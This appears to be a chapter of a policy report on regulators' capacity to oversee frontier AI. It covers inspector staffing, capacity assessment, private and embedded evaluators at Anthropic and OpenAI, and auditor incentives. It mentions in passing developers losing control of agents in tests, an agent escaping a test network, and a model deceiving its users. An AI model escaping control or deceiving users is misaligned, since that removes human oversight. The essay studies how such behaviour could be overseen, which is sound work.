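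### Inspectors and lawyers

The kind of work staff do matters as much as how many there are. Rory Van Loo, an American law professor, compared the numbers of monitors and lawyers at US agencies. Monitors, such as bank examiners and safety inspectors, routinely collect information from companies without first suspecting a breach. Stein and colleagues reproduce his 2019 figures. The percentages show monitors as a share of monitors and lawyers combined, excluding all other employees.

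| Agency | What it regulates | Monitors as a share of monitors and lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration | Medicines, medical devices and food | 98% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear power | 93% |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Aviation | 93% |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | National banks | 93% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Pollution | 60% |
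| Securities and Exchange Commission | Financial markets | 53% |
| Federal Communications Commission | Telecommunications | 34% |
| Federal Trade Commission | Consumer protection and competition | 3% |

An agency with 90 monitors, 10 lawyers and 900 other employees would score 90 per cent, although monitors make up only 9 per cent of its workforce. An agency with a high score may also have too few monitors.

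The differences between agencies are still large enough to be informative. Where one failure can kill many people or bring down a bank, agencies employ mostly people who look for problems in advance. The Federal Trade Commission, at the other extreme, mainly brings cases after it learns of a possible breach, so it depends on complaints, journalists and other outside sources to find out what companies are doing. If it became the main enforcer of the promises six companies made at the White House in September, it would have almost nobody whose regular job was to check whether the companies were keeping them.

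An AI regulator that wants to prevent serious harm should therefore probably be staffed more like an aviation or nuclear regulator, mostly with engineers and inspectors. It still needs enough lawyers, because a developer with billions in revenue will contest any large fine. If the AI Office's evaluation unit grew to 160 testers while two lawyers handled every appeal, the office would make many more findings of breach than it could defend in court.

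## Assessing capacity and mapping who holds which resources

An outsider can count an agency's testers and lawyers in an afternoon, but would need much longer to find out whether the testers would have noticed weak safeguards on the imagined hacking model and whether the developer would have fixed them.

An assessment of regulation can measure its inputs (such as laws and staff), how companies behave, or how much harm occurs. Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, favours measuring harm where possible, because the rules exist to reduce it. Many assessments of AI governance measure only the laws. Schwab and colleagues note, for example, that the Stanford AI Index counts the AI-related bills that G20 countries have passed. Such a count gives a bill that funds research the same weight as one that lets an agency block the release of an AI system.

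### One row for each actor

Black assessed capacity with a table that lists twelve kinds of actor in financial regulation, from the World Bank to individual consumers, with a short judgement of each one's resources. Consumer groups and charities, for instance, often have little money or expertise, but may have good access to the media and can give a regulator legitimacy. Three more columns describe the legal, market and political context, which can change how useful a resource is.

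A table like this can help a regulator find allies it has overlooked, but it is a rough measure. Black calls hers preliminary and says a proper assessment would have to study each actor in detail within each regulatory system. Many of her cells contain little more than the word "variable", and she sets no scale, so two well-informed people could fill in the same cell differently.

Listing actors in separate rows also hides how one actor can strengthen another. In Black's example, a compliance officer inside a financial firm gets managers' attention more easily when an enforcement official is putting pressure on the firm. Pressure from the AI Office could help a safety engineer at an AI developer in the same way.

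### Scoring policies on paper

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic method and applies it to seven countries and the EU. It scores all of a jurisdiction's official policies together, including its strategies, funding programmes and voluntary guidance. It does this because a well-known law may leave its details to later rules, while a little-known guide may explain exactly what to do but carry no penalty.

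The criteria cover serious risks, protection for people affected by AI systems, and whether the responsible institutions can carry out their tasks. For each item, the scorer chooses from a ranked set of descriptions and cites the provision that supports the choice. The scorer also records the search method, any missing evidence and the cut-off date, so another researcher can trace and dispute the score. A country gets no credit for more computers or a larger AI workforce, which Prabhakar and colleagues describe separately.

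They say the scores describe policy on paper and do not estimate how well anyone enforces it. The difference can be large. Kutscher (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, points out that Article 70 obliges every member state to give its authorities adequate money, infrastructure and expert staff. A scorer could reasonably give that clause high marks for readiness, but it also applied to the six states that had not designated a single authority by June 2026. A year earlier, Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that some states had yet to settle their designations a week before the legal deadline.

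Enforcement of the EU's data protection law had given some warning of this. Kutscher cites the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection regulators, as observing that the resources committed varied between those regulators, even though they were all enforcing the same law.

Scores can also understate capacity. A method that awards points for legal duties would give Britain few for UK AISI, which has no statutory basis but regularly tests frontier models before release.

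Researchers keep counting laws because laws are public and change slowly enough to compare, and because anyone can check the count. By contrast, a developer's decision to delay a release after a worrying test may leave no public trace. A government that wants a better score can also pass a law in one session of parliament, while building a good testing team takes years.

### Twenty jurisdictions, one provision at a time

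Schwab and colleagues went further than most researchers who count laws. They searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, and found 101 documents relevant to general-purpose AI. They coded 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision they recorded details including who had the duty, how binding it was and the consequences of ignoring it.

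They also recorded 205 cases in which a completed search found no rule, so readers can distinguish a country without a rule from one that nobody checked. AI models proposed most of the entries, a researcher compared each one with the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of them, and half the jurisdictions have none of their own. Britain has 12, all in its online safety and crime laws, and none of the 12 puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

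Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding. Only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's 2025 AI law, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. Ninety of the 136 provide for organisations to assess themselves.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. UK AISI and the institutes in Canada, Germany, India and Australia cannot. The pattern is similar among the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified as having some role in governing AI. Of the 31 created for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those is a Kenyan office that has been proposed in a bill but not yet created. More than half of the older bodies, mostly ministries and established regulators, have some enforcement powers.

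#### What the 22 per cent leaves out

The figure is a share of provisions, and by default each section of a document counts as one provision. Suppose a statute puts ten duties in one section, while a voluntary guide spreads ten suggestions over ten sections. Half of the twenty items would be binding, but the method would record one binding provision out of eleven, or 9 per cent. Schwab and colleagues warn that their counts show where rules are dense, not where they are strong.

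They also built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU's strong result is partly due to that choice. They left out defence and national security, where governments often publish little, and they did not study the United States or China. The twenty jurisdictions are not a representative sample. The main pattern still seems robust, because it held when they dropped twelve documents that define generative AI by its output and do not address general-purpose models more broadly.

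Their conclusion that the gap outside the EU is one of authority and not of capability goes beyond their data. They recorded each body's powers but, as they acknowledge elsewhere, not its staff, budget or technical skill. The data can show that the Canadian and Indian institutes lack enforcement powers, but not whether either could evaluate a frontier model well. Some of these bodies may therefore lack both authority and capability.

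### Asking the people involved

Interviews can reveal regulatory power that is easy to miss when reading only the law. Japan looks weak in the dataset because it has no binding provisions there, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". An expert reviewer explained that a bank in the United Arab Emirates could lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's supposedly non-binding guidance on AI.

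Tervo, Väyrynen and Iivari (2026), in *If The Authorities Do Not Have Sufficient Resources*, studied how Finland began to set up its authorities under the AI Act. They found that the authorities were a source of uncertainty for the companies they were going to regulate. The full title quotes a worry that an authority without enough resources could become a bottleneck and slow the adoption of AI. Companies do not always benefit from a weak regulator, because a firm that needs an answer before it can sell a product may prefer a strict authority over a lenient one if only the strict one replies.

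Tervo and colleagues recommend that governments assess a candidate authority on four capacities before appointing it. They also want authorities to set up ways of cooperating, both within each country and across the EU. Finland has a particular need for this because its system involves fifteen regulators, with the transport and communications agency, Traficom, as coordinator, according to MLex's *New powers for Finnish data watchdog as EU’s AI Act takes effect* (2026). Fifteen bodies make 105 possible pairs, and a coordinator can reduce that to fourteen main lines of contact. The Finnish law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, names every authority, but a scorer could not tell from it whether a company knows which one to call.

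Interviews have their own biases, because officials have a reason to say that their agency needs more money and companies have a reason to say that their regulator is slow. A study of one country can reveal a problem but not how common it is elsewhere.

### Why results are hard to measure

The most direct test of a regulator is whether it prevents harm, but the harms that matter most in frontier AI are rare. Suppose that a country faces a 10 per cent chance each year of a disastrous AI-assisted attack, and that a good regulator would halve it to 5 per cent while a useless one would leave it unchanged. The chance of five years without a disaster is 59 per cent (0.9⁵) with a useless regulator and 77 per cent (0.95⁵) with a good one. After five such years, someone who initially thought the regulator equally likely to be good or useless should be only 57 per cent confident that it is good.

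Smaller incidents are more frequent but harder to interpret. If reports double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, or the regulator may have persuaded companies to report what they used to hide. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Even a real improvement may not be due to the regulator, since it could come from better models or from a developer's fear of lawsuits.

Company behaviour is a reasonable compromise for measuring a regulator's capacity. An agency could publish how many days it waited for access to each model, what share of the flaws it found were repaired, and how many of the repairs still worked three months later. These figures are a better measure of capacity than headcount, and they are available sooner than evidence about disasters.

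A government could also run a drill. It might give its testers two weeks to find ten flaws planted in a model, then time how long its lawyers take to draft an enforceable order. Staff would probably try harder than usual, so the result would be closer to the agency's best performance than to its typical one. But if the testers found only three flaws, or the order took four months, the government would discover these weaknesses without anyone getting hurt.

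### Who holds what in advanced AI

The table below applies Black's format to the task of finding out whether the imagined hacking model is safe to release, and getting the developer to act if it is not. "High" means an actor has enough of the resource to do its part without help. "Medium" means it has some, or has it only while others cooperate. The judgements are for December 2026. Those for insurers, courts and suppliers rest mainly on how such bodies work in general, since they have little record of overseeing frontier models.

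| Actor | Information | Expertise | Money | Authority and legitimacy | Strategic position | Organisational capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | High: hold the weights, logs and test results | High: built the model | High: large revenues and investment | Low: can bind their own staff, but have a weak claim to decide public risks | High: control access to the model | Medium: can act within hours, but have lost control of agents in tests |
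| EU AI Office | Medium: can demand documents and access, but companies write the replies | Medium: has a small evaluation unit | Medium: has public funds, but low pay and no clear plan for computing | High: can investigate, fine and order withdrawal | High: can close the EU market to a model | Medium: has had its powers only since August |
| National authorities in the EU | Low: see products more than models | Low to medium: compete for the same few specialists | Varies by country | Medium: have power over AI systems, but little over models | Medium: can remove a product from one market | Low to medium: many started late |
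| UK AISI | Medium: sees what developers agree to share | High: has a large technical team | High: well funded for a testing body | Low: commands respect, but has no legal powers | Low: developers can manage without it | High: tests models routinely, though ministers can change its remit |
| CAISSI | Medium: relies on voluntary agreements | Medium: has evaluators, but its hiring has stalled | Low: receives $10 million a year | Low: has no powers, and critics doubt its independence | Low: its parent department controls exports, but it does not | Low: had three heads in a year |
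| US states | Medium: receive incident reports and published plans | Low: have no duty to test models | Unclear: New York's office is new | Medium: can sue, but cannot block a release | Medium: several leading developers are based in California | Unclear: have handled few cases |
| Security agencies | High: run classified tests and receive private warnings | High on hacking, less clear elsewhere | High: draw on security budgets | Medium: have official standing, but little public scrutiny | Medium: can call on other agencies' powers | Unclear: work in secret |
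| Private evaluators | Medium: depend on the developer's permission | High: specialise in testing | Medium: pay well, but are small | Low: have a good reputation and no powers | Low: developers can turn them away | Medium: cannot cover every release |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Medium: see how much computing a customer uses, but not what its model can do | Medium: know hardware better than model safety | High: include some of the world's richest companies | Low: have only their contracts | High: can refuse chips or cut off computers | Medium: can act fast, but some have a stake in developers |
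| Insurers | Low: know what applicants tell them | Low: have few past AI losses to learn from | High: hold reserves to pay claims | Low: have only their policy terms | Low to medium: matter only if developers need cover | Medium: price common risks well and rare disasters badly |
| Courts | Low: learn about a model only when someone sues | Low: rely on expert witnesses | Medium: leave most costs to the parties | High: give binding judgements | Medium: can uphold or cancel a regulator's order | Medium: follow careful but slow procedures |
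| Employees | High: see results that companies do not publish | High: do the technical work | Low: may lose their income by speaking out | Low: have no powers, but make credible witnesses | Medium: are hard to replace if many object together | Low: act mostly as individuals |
| Civil society and the press | Low to medium: use leaks, public documents and users' accounts | Varies widely | Low: often depend on donations or small budgets | Medium: have no legal powers, but can confer or damage legitimacy | Medium: can harm a company's reputation | Varies widely |

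Some of these entries could change quickly. For example, if a court ruled that the AI Act exempts test incidents as research, the AI Office's entry for information would fall. If Parliament gave UK AISI a right to test models, the institute's information and authority would both improve, even if it hired no new engineers.

### Knowledge without power, and power without knowledge

UK AISI, private evaluators and employees know a lot about frontier models but cannot compel the companies to do anything. National authorities and courts, which can give binding orders, know little about the models. The AI Office is better placed because it can use its powers to obtain information and also buys expertise. Schwab and colleagues report that METR has a contract to help the office with methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

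A good finding is worth little unless it reaches someone who can use it, and the law often does not require assessors to pass it on. Among the provisions on assessing large-scale risks that Schwab and colleagues coded, fewer than a quarter require the assessor to share the result with a named authority.

A weak connection between testers and the bodies with power to act can greatly reduce the chance that a serious flaw is addressed. Suppose testers find such a flaw 80 per cent of the time, a quarter of their findings reach a body with power, and this body acts on 90 per cent of what it receives. The chance that it acts on the flaw is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Hiring better testers, who find 95 per cent of flaws, raises the chance only to 21 per cent. Getting every finding to the right body, with the original testers, raises it to 72 per cent.

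There is a reasonable case for keeping testers and enforcers apart. A developer may be more open with a tester who cannot fine it, and a tester who never has to defend a fine may find it easier to admit doubt. American aviation has a somewhat similar arrangement, in which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot give orders to airlines, while the Federal Aviation Administration can. This separation works because the law requires the transport secretary to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. A testing institute without powers is much weaker if nobody has to reply to it.

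The table also includes actors that could stop the model but have no mandate to judge it. For example, a cloud company could cut off the developer's access to its computers, but no law makes it responsible for deciding which models are safe. Even if it decided correctly, people could fairly question its right to decide. Its strategic position is only potential capacity until a law or contract specifies when it should act and on whose evidence.

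Developers have more of these resources than anyone else. Black observes that every regulatory system relies on the regulated firms to set internal standards, monitor themselves and correct their own staff, and she thinks the useful question is how to make firms better at this. A frontier developer already has the money and the engineers, so improvement probably depends less on extra resources than on the conditions under which it uses them, such as whether a safety team can delay a release that the sales team wants.

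### A check against the AI Act

Kutscher's map of the actors around the AI Act is a partial check on the table. She separates the legal powers the Act confers from other resources, particularly expertise, organisation and money. Her map covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves out general-purpose models, so we can use it to check the table's broad pattern but not most of the individual judgements.

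Kutscher finds a broadly similar pattern, in which the large AI companies have by far the most technical knowledge, giving them an advantage when they advise on policy or help write technical standards. Civil society groups have legitimacy but lack money, organisation and, above all, expertise. She doubts that the Act's efforts to include them will be enough to change this.

She also describes the European Commission as having a stronger position than the AI Office alone has in the table. The Commission writes the guidelines on what counts as an AI system, can amend several of the Act's annexes, and chooses the experts on the Scientific Panel and most members of the Advisory Forum. This concentrates useful powers in one place, but the Commission therefore selects many of the people who are supposed to give it independent advice.

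The most important actors missing from the table are the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. These private organisations turn the Act's general requirements for high-risk systems into detailed technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have complied, so Kutscher regards the two bodies as close to lawmakers. Readers also have to pay for the standards, which can be expensive. The omission matters less for frontier models at the moment, since Schwab and colleagues found that no official standard for general-purpose models yet existed. Once one does, its writers will strongly influence what counts as a safe model.

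Kutscher's map also has gaps. It omits chip suppliers, insurers and security agencies, largely because it starts from the text of the AI Act, which exempts national security. This kind of map is good for finding everyone with a role under the Act, but it can miss an actor that could stop a model by other means, as the US government did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

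## Using private evaluators and auditors

The AI Office already pays METR to help with risk assessment methods, and a government short of engineers could rely on private evaluators for much more of its work. Private bodies can pay higher salaries than a ministry can, and they can hire faster. One evaluator can also test a model on behalf of several countries, so the developer does not have to repeat the same test in each.

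Private evaluation works only if the evaluator is competent, has enough staff and access, and can report bad news without being penalised. Suppose the developer of the imagined hacking model chooses an evaluator, pays it and receives the only copy of its report. If the evaluator reports that the safeguards fail, it may lose next year's contract, and the government may still never hear about the failure.

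### Which audits to give to private firms

Stein and colleagues drew on case studies of high-risk industries to develop a rule for dividing audits between public and private bodies. They distinguish four types of auditor: a public body, an outsider appointed by the government, an outsider chosen by the audited company, and the company's own staff. An outside auditor has a reason to be lenient if it needs the company to rehire it, but a reason to do good work if it needs the government to reappoint it.

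The rule has three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is critical if the possible harm is severe, the risks are poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to check, or the evidence is sensitive. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor appointed by the government.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently, or could acquire them. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
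3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

A government can apply the rule separately to designing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. In the United States, for example, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on radio devices, while public bodies check the auditors.

A security audit of the hacking model would test whether thieves could copy its weights. The auditors would inspect the buildings, check who can log in and try to break into the network. Theft could do severe and irreversible harm, which is a reason to use a public auditor. But the methods are mature and many firms already use them for other clients, so Stein and colleagues would leave most security audits to a private market under public oversight. They make an exception for audits that expose information whose release would harm the public. A sensible compromise would be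 for a private firm to check the ordinary controls and a public body to test the defences against a foreign intelligence service.

Testers who retrain the same model to find out the worst it could do need white-box access to its weights, and their notes could serve as instructions for an attack. They have no standard procedure for deciding when they have tried hard enough, and few people have the skill. The audit is critical, and there are few enough frontier models for a public body to handle the audits. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend using a public body or an appointed auditor, perhaps in a joint team with senior people from the developer. METR's engineers could join such a team and do the same work as before, but the government would select them.

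Stein and colleagues inferred the rule from how existing industries divide the work. As with their staffing estimates, they did not measure whether the audits worked, so they have to assume that a good match between auditor and task produces good results. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet the Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

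### Private regulators that compete

An ordinary auditor checks a company against rules that someone else wrote. Under a proposal called "regulatory markets", private bodies would also write the technical rules. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains how it would work.

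The government sets an outcome, for instance that an AI model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It then licenses several private regulators, which work out the tests and safeguards needed to achieve it. Every developer must sign up with one of them, and a developer in good standing with its private regulator is in good standing with the government. The government checks whether the private regulators' methods achieve the outcome, and can suspend or withdraw the licence of any regulator whose methods do not.

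Hadfield wants to fix two problems. Governments do not know enough to write detailed technical rules for AI, so they leave the details to companies and industry-led standards bodies. Those bodies also end up deciding how much risk is acceptable, which she thinks elected governments should decide. Under her proposal, the government would set the acceptable level of risk, and competing firms would have a commercial reason to invest in better ways of meeting it.

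The closest existing model Hadfield describes is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and oversees its work. But FINRA has no competitors, and the commission does not judge it by outcomes, so its record is only limited evidence for her version.

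Private regulators could compete for clients by being lenient, but Hadfield argues that one that went too far would lose its licence and therefore all its clients. She thinks companies would probably be no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones, partly because fees and investment would pay for expertise that political budgets do not.

Her reply is strongest where bad results are visible. For example, a government can count the accidents that self-driving cars cause and compare them with those of human drivers. To guard against a biological attack, it would have to judge whether a private regulator's tests were too easy before an attack happened, which takes much of the expertise that it was trying to borrow.

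The frontier market may also be too small for this kind of competition. If three private regulators shared six developers equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its fees if one left. A developer could threaten to leave unless it got easier tests. Hadfield expects governments to find private regulators easier to oversee than the companies themselves, partly because there would be fewer regulators than companies. That may be true for the thousands of firms that use AI to screen job applicants, but the smaller number would help little when there are only six frontier developers.

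### Audits in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Hadfield and Clark's idea into a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards, certify developers that meet them, and audit those developers every year. In return, certified developers would get a "safe harbour", so people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue its developer for damages under tort law.

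If criminals used a certified hacking model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer under tort law unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of the model, so the hospital could still sue if an agent escaped from the developer's test network and did the same damage.

Ball argues that courts are a poor place to set the first standards for frontier AI, because judges and juries have no particular expertise in it and the facts of whichever case came first would shape the rules. He also points out that American law does not usually hold telephone or electricity companies responsible for what criminals do with their services. But the criminals who attacked the hospital probably could not pay for the damage, so the hospital would bear a loss that the developer might otherwise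 have had to share. Ball suggests softer versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage.

The offer attracts developers only if they fear lawsuits. If a developer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $2 billion judgment over misuse, the protection is worth about $20 million a year, and the developer would pay $5 million for certification. If courts seldom held developers liable and the chance was only 0.1 per cent, the protection would be worth $2 million and the developer would have little financial reason to join. Ball's scheme therefore depends on the threat of lawsuits, which he considers a poor way to govern AI.

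| | Regulatory markets | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer have to take part? | Yes | No |
| Who pays the private regulator? | Developers, with some money from investors or donors | Presumably developers, through fees |
| Who chooses it? | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, from a licensed list |
| Who can revoke its licence? | The government | A government commission |
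| What happens to its clients then? | They need another licensed regulator | They all lose their legal protection |
| What does a compliant developer get? | Good standing with the government | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse |

Ball proposes a deliberately harsh penalty for lax private regulators. If a regulator's poor oversight of one company led to a major harm, the commission could revoke the regulator's licence and expose all its other clients to lawsuits. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid regulators known for leniency. But the commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of a regulator that had certified half the industry, because doing so would also punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

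### Evaluators inside the companies

No country has adopted either proposal for frontier developers, but in late 2026 two companies let private evaluators work inside their offices. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company had already supported independent tests of early, unreleased models since GPT-4. But outsiders often saw a model only shortly before it was released.

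Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests late in development could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Late tests also miss internal use and do not show how well the company's monitoring works or how its staff respond to a warning. The argument is sound, although Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to offer embedded evaluation.

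In February and March 2026, METR tried a broader kind of assessment, studying the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements are useful because readers cannot judge the importance of a redaction themselves.

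In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

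OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. Each assessor has an agreed scope, and OpenAI's procedures include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a way to settle disputes.

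Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each set out some of the terms of the pilot. The table compares these terms with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited access covering training, evaluations and internal use | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected internal tests |
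| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes reports and can explain the limits of its work | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for the redaction of non-public information |
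| How it ends | Anthropic promised ongoing access, but no law obliges it to continue | After four months | After six weeks, with a broader assessment intended for early 2027 |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its users, it can tell the company but not the public. The full findings also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there. The committee is independent of the company's managers but is part of OpenAI's own governance.

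Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It cannot force OpenAI to agree, but readers will be able to see any refusal. If OpenAI declined eight of twenty requests, readers would know to treat a reassuring report with caution.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but welcomes its choice of credible assessors, whom it was not forced to admit. He thinks the programme could plausibly satisfy the weaker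 commitment in the White House accord.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before METR's team started, that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR would have. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic.

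Anthropic has since given METR the right to publish without a veto, which answers part of this criticism. It does not answer the complaint about authority, which is the main weakness in Amodei's comparison with banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings. Expelling METR after a critical report would badly damage Anthropic's reputation, but no regulator could order the company to let the team back in.

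Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If much of Anthropic's share paid for Accenture's work, Accenture would struggle to meet the standard of financial independence. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it could lose other income if its evaluators delayed a popular model. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

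### What happens when companies pay their auditors

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013.

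Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff also repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), but the repeat measurements put the share at 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants they audited cut their pollution by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation, although the legal limits had not changed.

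The researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment does not show exactly how much each change contributed. But auditors working in the same state became much more accurate when their incentives changed, so lack of skill alone does not explain the dishonest auditing.

Bond ratings offer similar evidence. In 1970, the rating agency Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead of the investors who buy them, and its rival Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that in the years between, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

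Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 later lost it. Payment by issuers was one reason, but the agencies also badly misjudged how far house prices could fall. A regulator that relied on the agencies would have needed to check both their incentives and their methods.

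The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic have only some of the features that worked in Gujarat. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, apart from the use of computers and office space. But OpenAI chose Transluce, approves the staff it sends and decides what they see. Transluce also hopes for broader access in 2027, which gives it a reason not to antagonise the company.

A government could copy more of the Gujarat system by collecting fees from all developers in one fund, choosing the evaluator for each model and having someone else repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would be harder because few evaluators have the necessary skills. If only three could test a model's hacking ability and one had recently worked for its developer, the government would have two to choose from.

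Repeating a test of an AI model is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney again. Two honest evaluators may get different results because they used different tools or one gave the model more time. The developer would have to preserve the exact version that the first evaluator tested, and that evaluator would have to record its method in detail. Otherwise, a difference in results would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

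### Who answers for a private evaluator

Black describes two ways to make an enrolled body accountable, and a system can combine them. The regulator can take responsibility for the body's work, or the body can answer directly to someone else, such as Parliament, the courts, consumers or the wider public.

A regulator can reasonably take responsibility for an enrolled body's work only if it can direct what that body does and is itself properly accountable. The AI Office could have this control when it appoints experts to evaluate a model, because it sets their task. If the Commission fined a developer based on their findings, it would have to defend those findings in court. A regulator has less control if the experts pass the work to a contractor, who passes part of it on again, and none if it merely relies on a private evaluator's report.

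Direct accountability can require a body to have a mandate from those it regulates, follow fair procedures, accept outside review of its work, or offer a remedy to people it harms. Black is concerned that many enrolled bodies answer only to a narrow group, as a trade association does to its members.

No public authority appointed METR to work inside Anthropic, so no regulator is responsible for the quality of its work there. METR answers mainly to the people who read its reports, and they can check only what Anthropic does not redact. If METR mistakenly reported that the safeguards on a model capable of hacking were sound, a hospital attacked with that model would have no obvious way to complain. METR can be held properly accountable for its work for the AI Office, because the office is its client and can reject a poor method.

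### How many public testers are still needed

Private evaluators reduce the testing a public body has to do. By the earlier estimate, fully evaluating twenty high-risk models a year would occupy 67 to 667 people. If private evaluators did all twenty evaluations and public staff repeated one in five, the public body would need 13 to 133 testers. It would also need people to license the evaluators, investigate complaints and defend its decisions in court.

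A public body can strongly deter false results by repeating a fifth of an evaluator's tests, chosen at random. If an evaluator gave five false results in a year, the chance that the body would repeat at least one of those tests is about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), which is a serious risk for an evaluator that could lose its licence over one false result. The checks are much less useful against an evaluator that gives only one false result, because they would miss it 80 per cent of the time.

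Although there are fewer public testers than private ones, they need as much skill and access, or they will have to accept the private evaluators' findings without being able to check them. Partly for this reason, Stein and colleagues recommend that public AI safety institutes carry out the critical audits themselves. This would also help the institutes develop standard methods. In aviation and medicine, public bodies gained experience through access to companies' information, and private auditors could take on more of the work once the methods were standard.

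A government also needs some spare testers of its own to make its threats to revoke evaluators' licences believable. If it revoked the licence of a firm that evaluated half the frontier models, someone would have to test those models until the developers found a replacement. Without its own testers, the government would have to delay the releases, let them go ahead untested, or leave the licence in place.

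## Designing rules and institutions around scarce capacity

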